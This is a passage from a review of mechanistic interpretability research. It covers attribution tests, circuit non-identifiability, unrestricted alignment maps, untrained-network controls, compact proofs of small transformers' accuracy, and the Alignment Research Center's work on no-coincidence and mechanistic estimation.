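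*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing networks that produce the same outputs but were developed differently. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, and each hidden neuron's activations also form a picture.

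One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and the system bred new ones by altering the networks that drew them. The search had no fixed target, and networks could gain neurons and connections over time. Kumar and colleagues rewrote an evolved network that draws a skull as an ordinary layered network, without changing what it computes. They also used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull.

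The trained network reproduced the picture, but its hidden neurons looked very different from those of the evolved network. Kumar and colleagues call its internal organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network computes a single concept in several disconnected places, and "entangled" means that parts that should be independent affect one another. The evolved network came closer to the opposite, which they call a unified factored representation.

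Two networks can draw the same symmetric picture in different ways. One might use a neuron that computes a bell curve of the horizontal coordinate. This neuron has the same value at equal distances left and right of the centre, so everything built on that neuron alone is symmetric. The other network might draw the two halves with separate neurons. Changing a weight in the first network alters both halves together, but in the second it may alter only one. When Kumar and colleagues varied individual weights, the evolved networks were much better at changing one meaningful aspect of the picture while keeping the rest intact.

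This is strong evidence that a simple function does not guarantee a simple mechanism. The two networks give the same output across the whole picture, so differences in how they generalise cannot explain the result, and the evolved network proves that a tidier solution existed. The experiment is weaker evidence about why training did not find it, because the evolved networks differed in their search method, their lack of a fixed target and their changing architecture, all at once. The comparison may also favour them, because the target picture came from an evolved network. Kumar and colleagues suspect that any method that pursues a single fixed objective, not just gradient descent, tends to produce fractured representations. They extend the hypothesis to language models by analogy.

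*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) is a follow-up that tries to induce the tidier organisation in a different way, by adding a learned penalty for irregular activation patterns. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) relates the problem to interventions. Two representations can give the same outputs on all observed data and still respond differently when someone changes their internal variables. If so, measuring accuracy more carefully on the same data would not reveal a fractured representation, but the interventions used to test causal abstraction might.

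*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes a more optimistic hypothesis, that transformers are biased towards tracking each part of the process behind the data separately. If the process has five independent parts with three possible states each, tracking every combination takes 3⁵ = 243 probabilities. Tracking each part separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10 numbers, which a network can store in separate directions of its activation space. This compact form loses no information when the parts are independent given what the network has seen, but it cannot represent every dependence between them. The hypothesis concerns only entanglement, so a transformer could keep the five parts in separate directions and still be fractured if it used different neurons to update the same part in different contexts.

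## Experiments that look for the predicted failures in trained networks

The experiments on simplicity bias measure which functions networks learn, not how well explanation methods work on those networks. Three groups have tested the methods directly, using trained networks and questions simple enough that the answers can be checked.

### Attribution scores against measured behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues followed their theorem about feature attribution with a test on ordinary trained networks. They used five tabular datasets (on wines, credit approvals, chess games, bacterial proteins and the age of shellfish) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starts. The image networks averaged 99%, 90% and 80% accuracy, respectively.

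They then asked two questions about single features of 20 test inputs. The recourse question is whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it does. The spurious-feature question is whether the output is sensitive to the feature. To find the true answers, they made 20 copies of each input, varying only that feature by up to a tenth of its range in each direction. For recourse, they compared the average output on the upper and lower halves of the copies. For spurious features, they counted the network as sensitive if its output varied more than it did in 80% of a reference sample.

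Using only the attribution scores, one can answer "yes" to the recourse question when the score exceeds some threshold, and "yes" to the spurious-feature question when the score's absolute value exceeds one. Bilodeau and colleagues tried 40 thresholds and, for each, recorded how often this rule gave "yes" when the true answer was yes and how often it gave "yes" when the true answer was no. If the two rates are equal, the rule does no better than random guessing.

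For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the two rates were close to equal in almost every experiment. Three simpler methods sometimes did much better on tabular data: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input). On images, all five methods performed about as well as guessing. Results were similar for neighbourhood sizes from a hundredth to half of the feature's range.

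The theorem concerns the worst networks in a class, but these results are averages over networks that gradient descent found, so the failure is not confined to specially built functions. The gradient's success on tabular data also fits the earlier bounds on smooth functions, since the gradient depends only on the network's behavior near the input, not all the way to the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues conjecture that the networks trained on tabular data were simpler, which would help the gradient.

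### Single pixels as features

The image results are harder to interpret because each feature was a single pixel. About four-fifths of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and if the baseline is also black, Integrated Gradients scores them all exactly zero, whatever their slopes. The impossibility theorem does not cover these pixels, because it assumes the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. Half of the altered copies of a black pixel also have negative brightness, which no real image has.

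For SHAP on images, Bilodeau and colleagues masked groups of pixels because single pixels have too many subsets to sample well. A pixel's score therefore partly reflects its neighbours, although the true answer concerns that pixel alone.

Changing one pixel also has very little effect on the output. With changes smaller than a hundredth of the range, the output sometimes did not change at the computer's precision. Some of the differences measured for larger changes may also be rounding errors, especially in a network that is almost certain of its answer. The plain gradient is provably reliable for small enough changes, so its failure on images suggests that the test causes part of it. Patches of an image would make better features and would be closer to what people look for in a saliency map.

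The tabular results do not have these problems and are the stronger evidence against SHAP and Integrated Gradients. But all the networks were small by current standards, and none was a language model. Bilodeau and colleagues also did not run the same test on untrained networks, so their results show that the scores were unreliable after training, but not whether training had improved them.

### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

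If a network is small enough, researchers can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to find out whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria. Their main example is a network trained to compute XOR, with two binary inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output.

They first looked for circuits by running every subnetwork by itself and keeping those that made no errors. They then interpreted each circuit by listing every way to assign a logic gate to each neuron that was consistent with its activations. The network had 85 error-free circuits, with an average of 536 interpretations each and 45,543 in total.

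They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that respond to interventions the way its variables do. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network. Every match had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, the standard measure, which is the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

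A second XOR network shows how one circuit can have so many interpretations. It had 59 perfect circuits, and one of the smaller ones had 24 interpretations, all of which give XOR. Both neurons in this circuit's first hidden layer have high activations when neither input is 1, lower ones when one input is, and the lowest when both are. To treat such a neuron as a logic gate, an investigator has to choose a cutoff that separates 0 from 1. The neuron computes "not both" with a low cutoff and "neither" with a high one. In 12 of the interpretations, the first neuron computes "not both" and the second "neither", and in the other 12 they swap roles.

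These interpretations conflict only because the search allows two values per neuron. The description "the activation falls as the number of 1s rises" is correct for each neuron and covers both interpretations. The number of circuits is also inflated in a sense, since two circuits count as different even if they differ only by one connection that has no effect.

Of 56 formulas for XOR, four matched the second network, but all four are versions of "at least one input is 1, but not both", two of them with a redundant step. None is the other familiar formula, "the first without the second, or the second without the first". For this network, the criteria therefore excluded a real alternative, although they left open which neurons carry out which step.

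### The effect of size and training on the counts

As the width of the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. The true numbers of interpretations are higher, because the search skipped circuits that used 70% or more of the network.

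By contrast, when Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four. Beyond four, they found no significant change.

Training for longer reduced the ambiguity only a little. Networks that reached a loss of 10⁻⁵ or less matched slightly fewer algorithms, but each algorithm still had as many matches. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but the average number of interpretations per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400, so the total number of interpretations went up. Balanced training data led to fewer circuits than data in which some inputs were much more common. Networks with random weights that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations, so training does not create the ambiguity. None of these changes to training came close to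 removing it.

Méloux and colleagues then trained a larger network to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart in MNIST. They could not list all its circuits, but they could list those in its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 that worked. Any working circuit in the earlier layers can be combined with any of these. So if the whole network has any working circuit that splits into these two parts, it has at least 3,209.

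It is unclear what these results imply for language models. An explanation of a network that computes XOR has to get only four cases right, so many explanations can fit a network with spare neurons. A language model has far more neurons, which should increase the number of explanations, but it also has far more to compute, which should reduce it. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but argue that someone would have to demonstrate this.

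According to Méloux and colleagues, any of the 85 circuits is enough for someone who only wants to predict the output, but the choice matters more to someone who wants to know what the network would do outside the tested cases, where the circuits may disagree. They do not expect a preference for the smallest circuit to resolve the ambiguity, because they doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

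### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) responds to this ambiguity by asking an easier question, whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it is. The method makes variants of each network by altering parts that do not matter for the task, so each variant should still use its original network's algorithm, and then compares activations. If the two networks use the same algorithm, a variant of the first should be about equally likely to resemble either network more closely. The score is 1 when both outcomes are equally likely and 0 when variants always resemble their own network more closely.

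They tested the method on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-coded six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Pairs with the same algorithm scored significantly higher than other pairs. Pairs with two different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

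They also applied it to language models on indirect object identification, the task from the first section of naming the person who receives a gift. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and that Pythia models, a family of open language models, use another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them.

This is encouraging because it shows that a measurement can recover known differences between trained language models. But some of the earlier problems remain. Sun and Toneva needed a circuit for each model to know which parts they could alter, and that circuit may not be the only one. Their measure of resemblance is also based on how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into the other's, so it could miss nonlinear similarities.

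### Why an unrestricted alignment map always succeeds

Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms to individual neurons or small groups of them. Sutter and colleagues let the alignment map transform a whole layer's activations before matching. They prove that some invertible map then always gives a perfect match, constructing the map in the proof one layer at a time.

There are only countably many texts, so they produce only countably many activation vectors in a given layer. If no layer loses information, each text has its own vector. Since there are uncountably many real numbers, the map can write a number that identifies the text into every output coordinate. Each variable in the algorithm can then have its own coordinate, because the input determines every variable's value. The network only needs enough neurons, in the right order, to provide these coordinates and leave one spare in each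 layer.

An intervention replaces one coordinate with its value from a second text. This produces a combination that no single text produces, in which one coordinate identifies the second text and the rest identify the first. Together, the coordinates determine what the algorithm would answer after the intervention. The map can translate this combination back into any activation vector that is not already in use, and the proof uses one that makes the remaining layers give the algorithm's answer.

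Such a vector exists because, by assumption, every layer can lead to every output. There are uncountably many, since a slight change to the vector does not change which answer ranks first. The map can therefore use a different one for each combination, which keeps it invertible. The last assumption, that the network solves the task, covers the cases with no intervention.

The finished map is in effect a large lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network's later layers do little more than output them. The construction does not depend on how the network got its weights. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely loses no information about its input. The assumption about outputs is less certain to hold, because a language model with a large vocabulary may have words it can never rank first, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this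 is rare in practice.

### Searching for a map

Sutter and colleagues used gradient descent to test whether such a map could be found in practice. They applied the map to a layer's activations, replaced some of the resulting coordinates with values from another input, inverted the map and ran the rest of the network. They kept the network's weights fixed and trained the map until the outputs matched the algorithm's.

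The experiments compared three kinds of map. The simplest leaves the activations unchanged, so each variable has to sit in its own set of neurons. The second is linear and can rotate or reflect the activations. The third is an invertible neural network, and adding layers or neurons makes it more powerful.

The first experiment used a small network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on the first section's task of comparing two equalities among four items. For an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the first two. An investigator might conclude that the network stores the equalities early and then combines them. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so this pattern disappeared. The most powerful map reached over 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights, which cannot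 do the task, so the theorem does not cover it.

One algorithm, which stores a copy of the first item and works out everything else in one step, did not match. No type of map got much above 50% accuracy on it, the level of guessing. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why they could not find one. The non-linear map fitted 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million it could not exceed 55% even on its training examples. They concluded that the map was probably too small for such a complicated function.

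Their measurements suggest that training had made the function complicated. They compared the distance between the closest pair of inputs that agree on both equalities with the distance between the closest pair that differ on at least one. The second distance was about twice the first among the raw inputs, about 19 times the first in the first hidden layer, and about 45 times in the third. The trained network still preserved the identity of the first item, since no two of the 1.28 million inputs had the same activations, but it had made the differences very small. The algorithm also matched somewhat better early in training, especially in the third layer, and then worse as training continued.

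In this case, training seems to make an unsuitable algorithm harder to fit, though fitting it remains possible in principle. The evidence is indirect, because a larger map might still have succeeded.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Restricting the search to linear maps makes sense if networks encode information linearly. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each piece of information occupies a linear subspace of a layer's activations, such as a line or a plane through the origin. For example, a model might encode whether a sentence is in the past tense along one direction. An investigator could then read the tense by measuring how far the activations extend in that direction, and change the tense by shifting them that way.

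The view that networks store information linearly falls between a stricter view, that individual neurons carry the information, and a more permissive one, that information can take any form, including curved surfaces. Sutter and colleagues point out that networks compute non-linear functions, so there is no reason to assume in advance that they store everything linearly.

Several studies have found exceptions. As Sutter and colleagues recount, White and colleagues found that a non-linear method recovers the grammatical structure of sentences better than a linear one with the same number of parameters. Csordás and colleagues found non-linear encodings in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. In language models, Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged around a circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers arranged along a helix.

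The circular encoding of days is one of the less serious exceptions, because a circle lies in a plane. A linear map can find that plane and swap everything in it, which replaces one day with another. Swapping along a single line would not be enough. Olah and Jermyn argue that the hypothesis should allow features with several dimensions, as long as they add and scale linearly. An encoding that no flat subspace can isolate is a more serious problem, because a linear map would miss a variable that the network uses.

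### Trained and random language models

Sutter and colleagues ran their main language-model experiment on four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was again indirect object identification, with the one-variable algorithm from the first section. They intervened in the middle layer and trained each map on a million examples.

With non-linear maps, the match was perfect for random weights at every size. After training, it stayed high in the two larger models but fell in the two smaller ones, which never learned the task. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the activations of small models come to point in similar directions, which makes the information in them harder for the map to extract.

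On the random 31-million-parameter model, the map's training loss stayed flat from about step 4,000 to step 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. This resembles a network learning to solve a problem. Since the model's own weights were random and fixed, any such learning had to happen in the map.

They also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to learn the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers gave a perfect match only later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own.

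Linear maps work better after training than before, which is evidence that training creates structure. A linear map cannot compute the order of the names from scattered information. It can only select a subspace to swap, so it works only if the model has gathered the information in that subspace and uses it later. The map, the data and the architecture were the same before and after training, so the improvement must come from the changes training made to the weights.

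Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read this as support for the linear representation hypothesis, but they say they cannot justify the intuition formally. A formal argument would need a principle for how complicated an alignment map may be, and nobody has one. Using linear maps to test whether information is encoded linearly also assumes part of the answer. The linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model, which suggests that they too can learn some of the task.

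These objections apply to the claim that the linear map reveals the model's true algorithm. They are weaker against the more modest claim that training made the model easier to align. If a linear map can learn part of the task on its own, it should also be able to do so with random weights, so the comparison with random weights accounts for this at least roughly.

### Names the map has not seen

In these experiments no sentence appeared in both the training and test sets, but the same names did. Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the 410-million-parameter model with entirely different names. With this change, the match for random weights disappeared:

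| Weights | Names in the test | Non-linear map | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Seen in training | Perfect | Well short of perfect |
| Trained | Seen in training | Perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Random | New | Failed | Failed |
| Trained | New | Perfect | Fairly high |

Sutter and colleagues say in their discussion that the maps fail to generalise to new names, but their detailed results show this failure only for random weights. They take this to mean that the random model's map depended on the particular names used to fit it. This is probably because random weights give each name an arbitrary pattern of activations, so the activations for "Juana gave it to" and "Mary gave it to" have nothing in common. The map has to be fitted to each name separately and doesn't work for new ones. A trained model can store the order of the names in the same way whatever the names are, so a map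 fitted to some names also works for others.

This is the most promising result for the idea that training makes it possible to identify a model's algorithm despite the theorem. Both models matched the algorithm perfectly on familiar names, but requiring the map to generalise distinguished them, without assuming that information is linear. However, the test covered a single algorithm on one model and task. Showing that generalisation can identify the right algorithm would also require trying several wrong ones on the trained model and finding that they fail. They might not fail, because the trained model contains a lot of well-organised information, which a powerful map might use to make the model appear to run an algorithm that it does not.

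The results also varied between training runs. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the original test, with shared names, on five other versions of the 410-million-parameter model, one version never learned the task. Another learned it but did not match the algorithm under any map they tried. They suspect they did not train the map well enough in that case because they lacked the computing power to tune it. If so, a failed match is weak evidence that a network does not use an algorithm.

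### Untrained networks as controls

Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, which are small models trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe can succeed by learning the property itself. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed training the probe on arbitrary labels as well, such as a random category for each word. If the probe predicts these labels nearly as well as the real property, its success on the real property is weak evidence about the network. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts later applied the same control to causal abstraction. Sutter and colleagues note that earlier work had found better-than-chance alignments in random networks, even with linear maps.

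Sparse autoencoders face the same difficulty. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models with random weights. To measure how interpretable the resulting features were, they had a language model describe each feature from examples and then use the description to predict where else the feature would be active. Features from random and trained models received similar scores.

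This does not mean that the features found in trained models are illusions. A random transformer still passes on information about which word it received, so a sparse autoencoder can find features that respond to one word or a few similar ones. These features are easy to describe, so they score well. Features in a trained model may be more abstract, such as ones that respond to a topic across many words. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring this abstractness directly and routinely including random models for comparison.

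A comparison with random weights also cannot detect every error. Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping a subspace in a trained model can have the expected effect on the output by activating a dormant pathway, even though the model does not normally use that subspace. Wu and colleagues replied that this result may depend on how one evaluates the method and what counts as a cause, and that an explanation is still useful if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions. A comparison with random weights would not settle this dispute, because training may have produced the dormant pathway.

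## Small networks whose behaviour has been proved from their structure

A comparison with random weights can show that training added structure, but not that anyone has understood the structure correctly. A stricter test is to use the proposed explanation in a proof about the network's behaviour. If the explanation leaves out something important, the proof will guarantee a lower level of performance than the network achieves. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers.

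### A proof about accuracy

The main experiments used lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, so there were 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starts, and the networks' average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%.

Each proof consists of a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The argument is short compared with the program's calculations, so the length of the proof is measured by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

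The argument covers all weights, so it doesn't require a theorem about what gradient descent produces. Training affects only how good the bound is. For a network without the expected structure, the program would still return a true bound, but probably one too low to be useful.

The simplest program is brute force, which runs the network on every input and counts the correct answers. The bound then equals the true accuracy, but each extra number in the list multiplies the work by at least 64. Lists of ten numbers have about 10¹⁸ possible inputs.

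### How the networks find the largest number

Each network has a single attention step, which gives the four numbers in the list positive weights that add up to 1. The score for each possible answer is a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers, plus a small direct contribution from the last one. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

Gross and colleagues found that increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, and that each number mainly raises the score of the answer equal to itself. The networks therefore attend to the largest number and copy it. On the list 50, 20, 3, 49, the number 50 gets about 77% of the weight and 49 gets nearly all the rest. On the list 50, 49, 49, 49, the number 50 gets only 53%, and the three 49s together get 47%.

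The order of the numbers hardly matters. Average accuracy was still 99.93% when Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position.

### Shortening the proof

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes an average. To compare a wrong answer with the right one, we subtract their scores and multiply the difference by the total of the attention weights before they are scaled to add up to 1. This total is positive, so the sign of the difference stays the same. If we ignore position, the result is a sum with a separate term for each number in the list.

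For a given largest number and last number, the sum most favours the wrong answer when every other place holds the one number that helps that answer most. Checking 50, 20, 20, 49 and 50, 3, 3, 49 therefore also covers 50, 20, 3, 49. Lists with at most three different numbers cover all the others, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of exponentially with the length of the list.

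To get below cubic growth, the program has to bound parts of the network separately and assume that they are all at their worst at once. These are five of the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks:

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
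| Attention and direct contribution reduced to their main patterns | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on what is left over | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. But most of the reduction in length comes from the architecture, since attention computes an average whatever the weights are. Training helps by making position nearly irrelevant, so assuming the worst order weakens the bound only slightly. Proofs shorter than the cubic one rely more on what the networks learned, and their bounds are much weaker.

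Some of this weakness comes from the proofs rather than the networks. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10y to a score and another contributes −10y plus an error of at most 0.1, where y is 0 or 1. The total never falls below −0.1. Minimising the parts separately gives 0 − 10.1 = −10.1, because it takes y = 0 in the first part and y = 1 in the second. Moving the average of the second part, −10y, into the first before minimising gives the correct −0.1. This trick raised the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with proofs of about the same length.

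### Structureless error

The attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. One pattern, in which the score depends only on the size of the attended number, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so the table has an effective dimension of about one.

Yet this was not enough for a short proof. The table is the product of four smaller matrices, and Gross and colleagues tried replacing each with its main pattern and bounding the leftovers without multiplying them out. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial.

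Small errors usually cancel, but a worst-case bound has to allow for the possibility that they don't. A thousand errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, while the worst case is 10, about 30 times as much. If four successive steps each exaggerated the error this much, the final bound would be about a million times too large. Gross and colleagues call these errors structureless because they look like noise, with no known pattern to explain why they don't build up. They suspect that often no short explanation exists.

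The gap between proved and actual accuracy measures what nobody has yet explained. It is probably also the clearest measure available of what training leaves unstructured, although a better proof can shrink it without any change to the network. The gap also depends on the structure of the weights. Among proofs of similar length that keep only the main attention pattern, the bounds tended to be higher for networks in which that pattern was more dominant.

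Gross and colleagues also could not find a much shorter way to bound the copying step, even though they knew what it did. They checked that the approach works on 604 more networks with other values of K, but all of these had one layer and one attention head.

### Modular addition with a small modulus

Networks that learn modular addition have a different structure, which addition modulo 5 can illustrate. This operation keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so 3 + 4 gives 2. If we represent each number a as an angle of 72a degrees, 3 and 4 become 216° and 288°, which add up to 504°. Subtracting a full turn of 360° leaves 144°, the angle for 2.

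A ReLU network can add angles with cosine-shaped weights. A neuron with phase φ computes

h = max(0, cos(72°a + φ) + cos(72°b + φ))

and adds h·cos(72°c + 2φ) to the score of each possible answer c. The two cosines inside h add up to 2 cos(36°(a − b)) cos(36°(a + b) + φ). Averaging the neuron's contribution over all phases gives the score

0.212 × |cos(36°(a − b))| × cos(72°(c − a − b)).

The last factor is largest when c equals a + b modulo 5. For 3 + 4, the scores are 0.172 for c = 2, 0.053 for c = 1 and c = 3, and −0.139 for c = 0 and c = 4. Without the cut-off at zero in h, every score would average to zero.

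*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a version with two random phases per neuron gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for weights shaped like square waves as well as cosines. These theorems assume idealised weights, so they show that the algorithm works but not that a given trained network uses it.

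A real layer has finitely many neurons, so its output is a sum rather than an average over all phases. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) treats this sum as an approximation to an integral and bounds the difference. The difference is small if the neurons' contributions change smoothly from one phase to the next and their weights are roughly proportional to the gaps between phases. One can check both conditions from the weights without running the network on every input.

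In the example with modulus 5, a neuron's contribution changes by at most 4|cos(36°(a − b))| per radian of phase. With N evenly spaced phases, the error in each score is at most 2π/N times the same cosine. The right answer leads the next best by 0.147 times that cosine, so 86 neurons are enough to guarantee that all 25 sums are correct. But five neurons with evenly spaced phases also get every sum right. The bound is loose because it assumes that the errors all go in the same direction, as do the proofs for the largest of four numbers.

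The smoothness here is a Lipschitz bound on how much the contribution changes between neighbouring neurons, rather than between neighbouring inputs. Proofs of this kind therefore depend on how regularly a network's neurons are arranged, as well as on the function it computes.

### Choosing between explanations of group operations

Modular addition and the combining of reorderings are both group operations. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, and doing one reordering after another always has the same effect as a single reordering. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks learn all group operations in the same way, by representing each element as a matrix and using the ReLU neurons to multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the experiments for reorderings of five and six objects but reached different conclusions.

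*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both earlier accounts missed much of the networks' internal structure. It offers a more complete explanation and tests it with compact proofs of accuracy. The proofs strongly supported this explanation for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed did not fit the explanation.

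Earlier experiments on XOR networks found thousands of explanations that passed the usual tests, with no principled way to choose between them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that a compact proof measures both how accurate an explanation is, by the tightness of the bound, and how simple it is, by the length of the proof. However, two explanations could still give equally good proofs. A high bound also certifies the network's accuracy, but sampling could already have estimated that. The bound is useful as evidence that the explanation accounts for the accuracy.

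### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

If structureless errors have no short explanation, worst-case proofs may never scale. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing these proofs with estimates that assume unexplained errors behave typically. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, studies this approach.

It starts from an idea of the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. These are logic circuits in which every gate, and so the whole circuit, maps different inputs to different outputs. (They are unrelated to circuits in the sense of parts of a neural network.)

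Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits to 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time program V that receives C and a string of advice, such that:

- for every C with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

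Property P would be an extreme coincidence in a circuit that behaved like a random permutation. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the probability of having none is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit does have property P, because it turns the final zeros into ones, and the advice could include this explanation.

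If the second condition covered all circuits without property P, instead of 99% of random ones, V would be an ordinary proof checker. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The actual condition is weaker and lets V accept some circuits that lack P, so acceptance is strong evidence of P rather than a guarantee.

The Alignment Research Center supports the conjecture mainly with the intuition behind Gowers's principle. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a further plausible assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose replacing random circuits with wide random neural networks, which brings the conjecture closer to machine learning. They prove that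 such networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function averages zero on Gaussian inputs. This condition holds for tanh, and for ReLU after subtracting a constant, but not for ReLU itself.

A trained network has a far lower loss than a random one, a surprising property that should have a reason. But the conjecture would imply only that short advice exists for certain circuits, not that anyone could find or understand it. The center does not require that people understand the explanations, as long as an algorithm can use them.

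### Estimates from weights and estimates from samples

In its current work, the Alignment Research Center aims to estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as efficiently as by running the network on random inputs. Averaging the outputs for 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The matching sampling principle, as stated in the center's *Competing with sampling*, holds that every architecture has an estimator that does at least as well in about the same time, for any weights. The estimator may use an explanation of the network whose length is at most proportional to the number of weights.

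The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term for which the center has no formal definition. Roughly, it means that the estimate must be derived from the network's structure, without assuming that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. The full statement averages over many related questions about the same network, because an explanation for a single question could simply contain the answer.

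Knowing a network's structure can help a great deal in estimating the probability of a rare event. Suppose a network's output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so finding one case by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about a million runs each, and multiply the results.

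The center's clearest success so far is with random networks. For a single ReLU neuron whose input has a standard normal distribution, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, while an estimate from 100 samples is typically off by about 0.06. In a wide random network, each later neuron's input is a sum of many small terms, so it is nearly normal too. An estimator can therefore pass means, variances and correlations from layer to layer, along with corrections for the small departures from normality.

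The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) presents an algorithm of this kind. For a fixed depth and a small enough target error, it is faster than sampling at the same accuracy, by a factor proportional to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the center's best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes needing less than a hundredth as many operations. They also sometimes estimated the probability of a rare event to within 30% when it was 100 times too small for sampling to detect with similar computation.

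These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling. They also scale worse with depth. In 2026 the center ran a public contest to improve them. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* lists networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep for the first phase, and 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep for the second.

### From random to trained networks

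The same methods do not work on trained networks, because training can make complicated dependencies between many neurons important, and the algorithm discards these. The center hopes that advice could identify which dependencies to track. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but not a solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which gradient descent trains only the output weights.

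The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, shows how quickly networks become harder to explain as they grow. The most closely studied ones read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. An explanation counts as good if it leads to an accurate estimate of how often the network is right.

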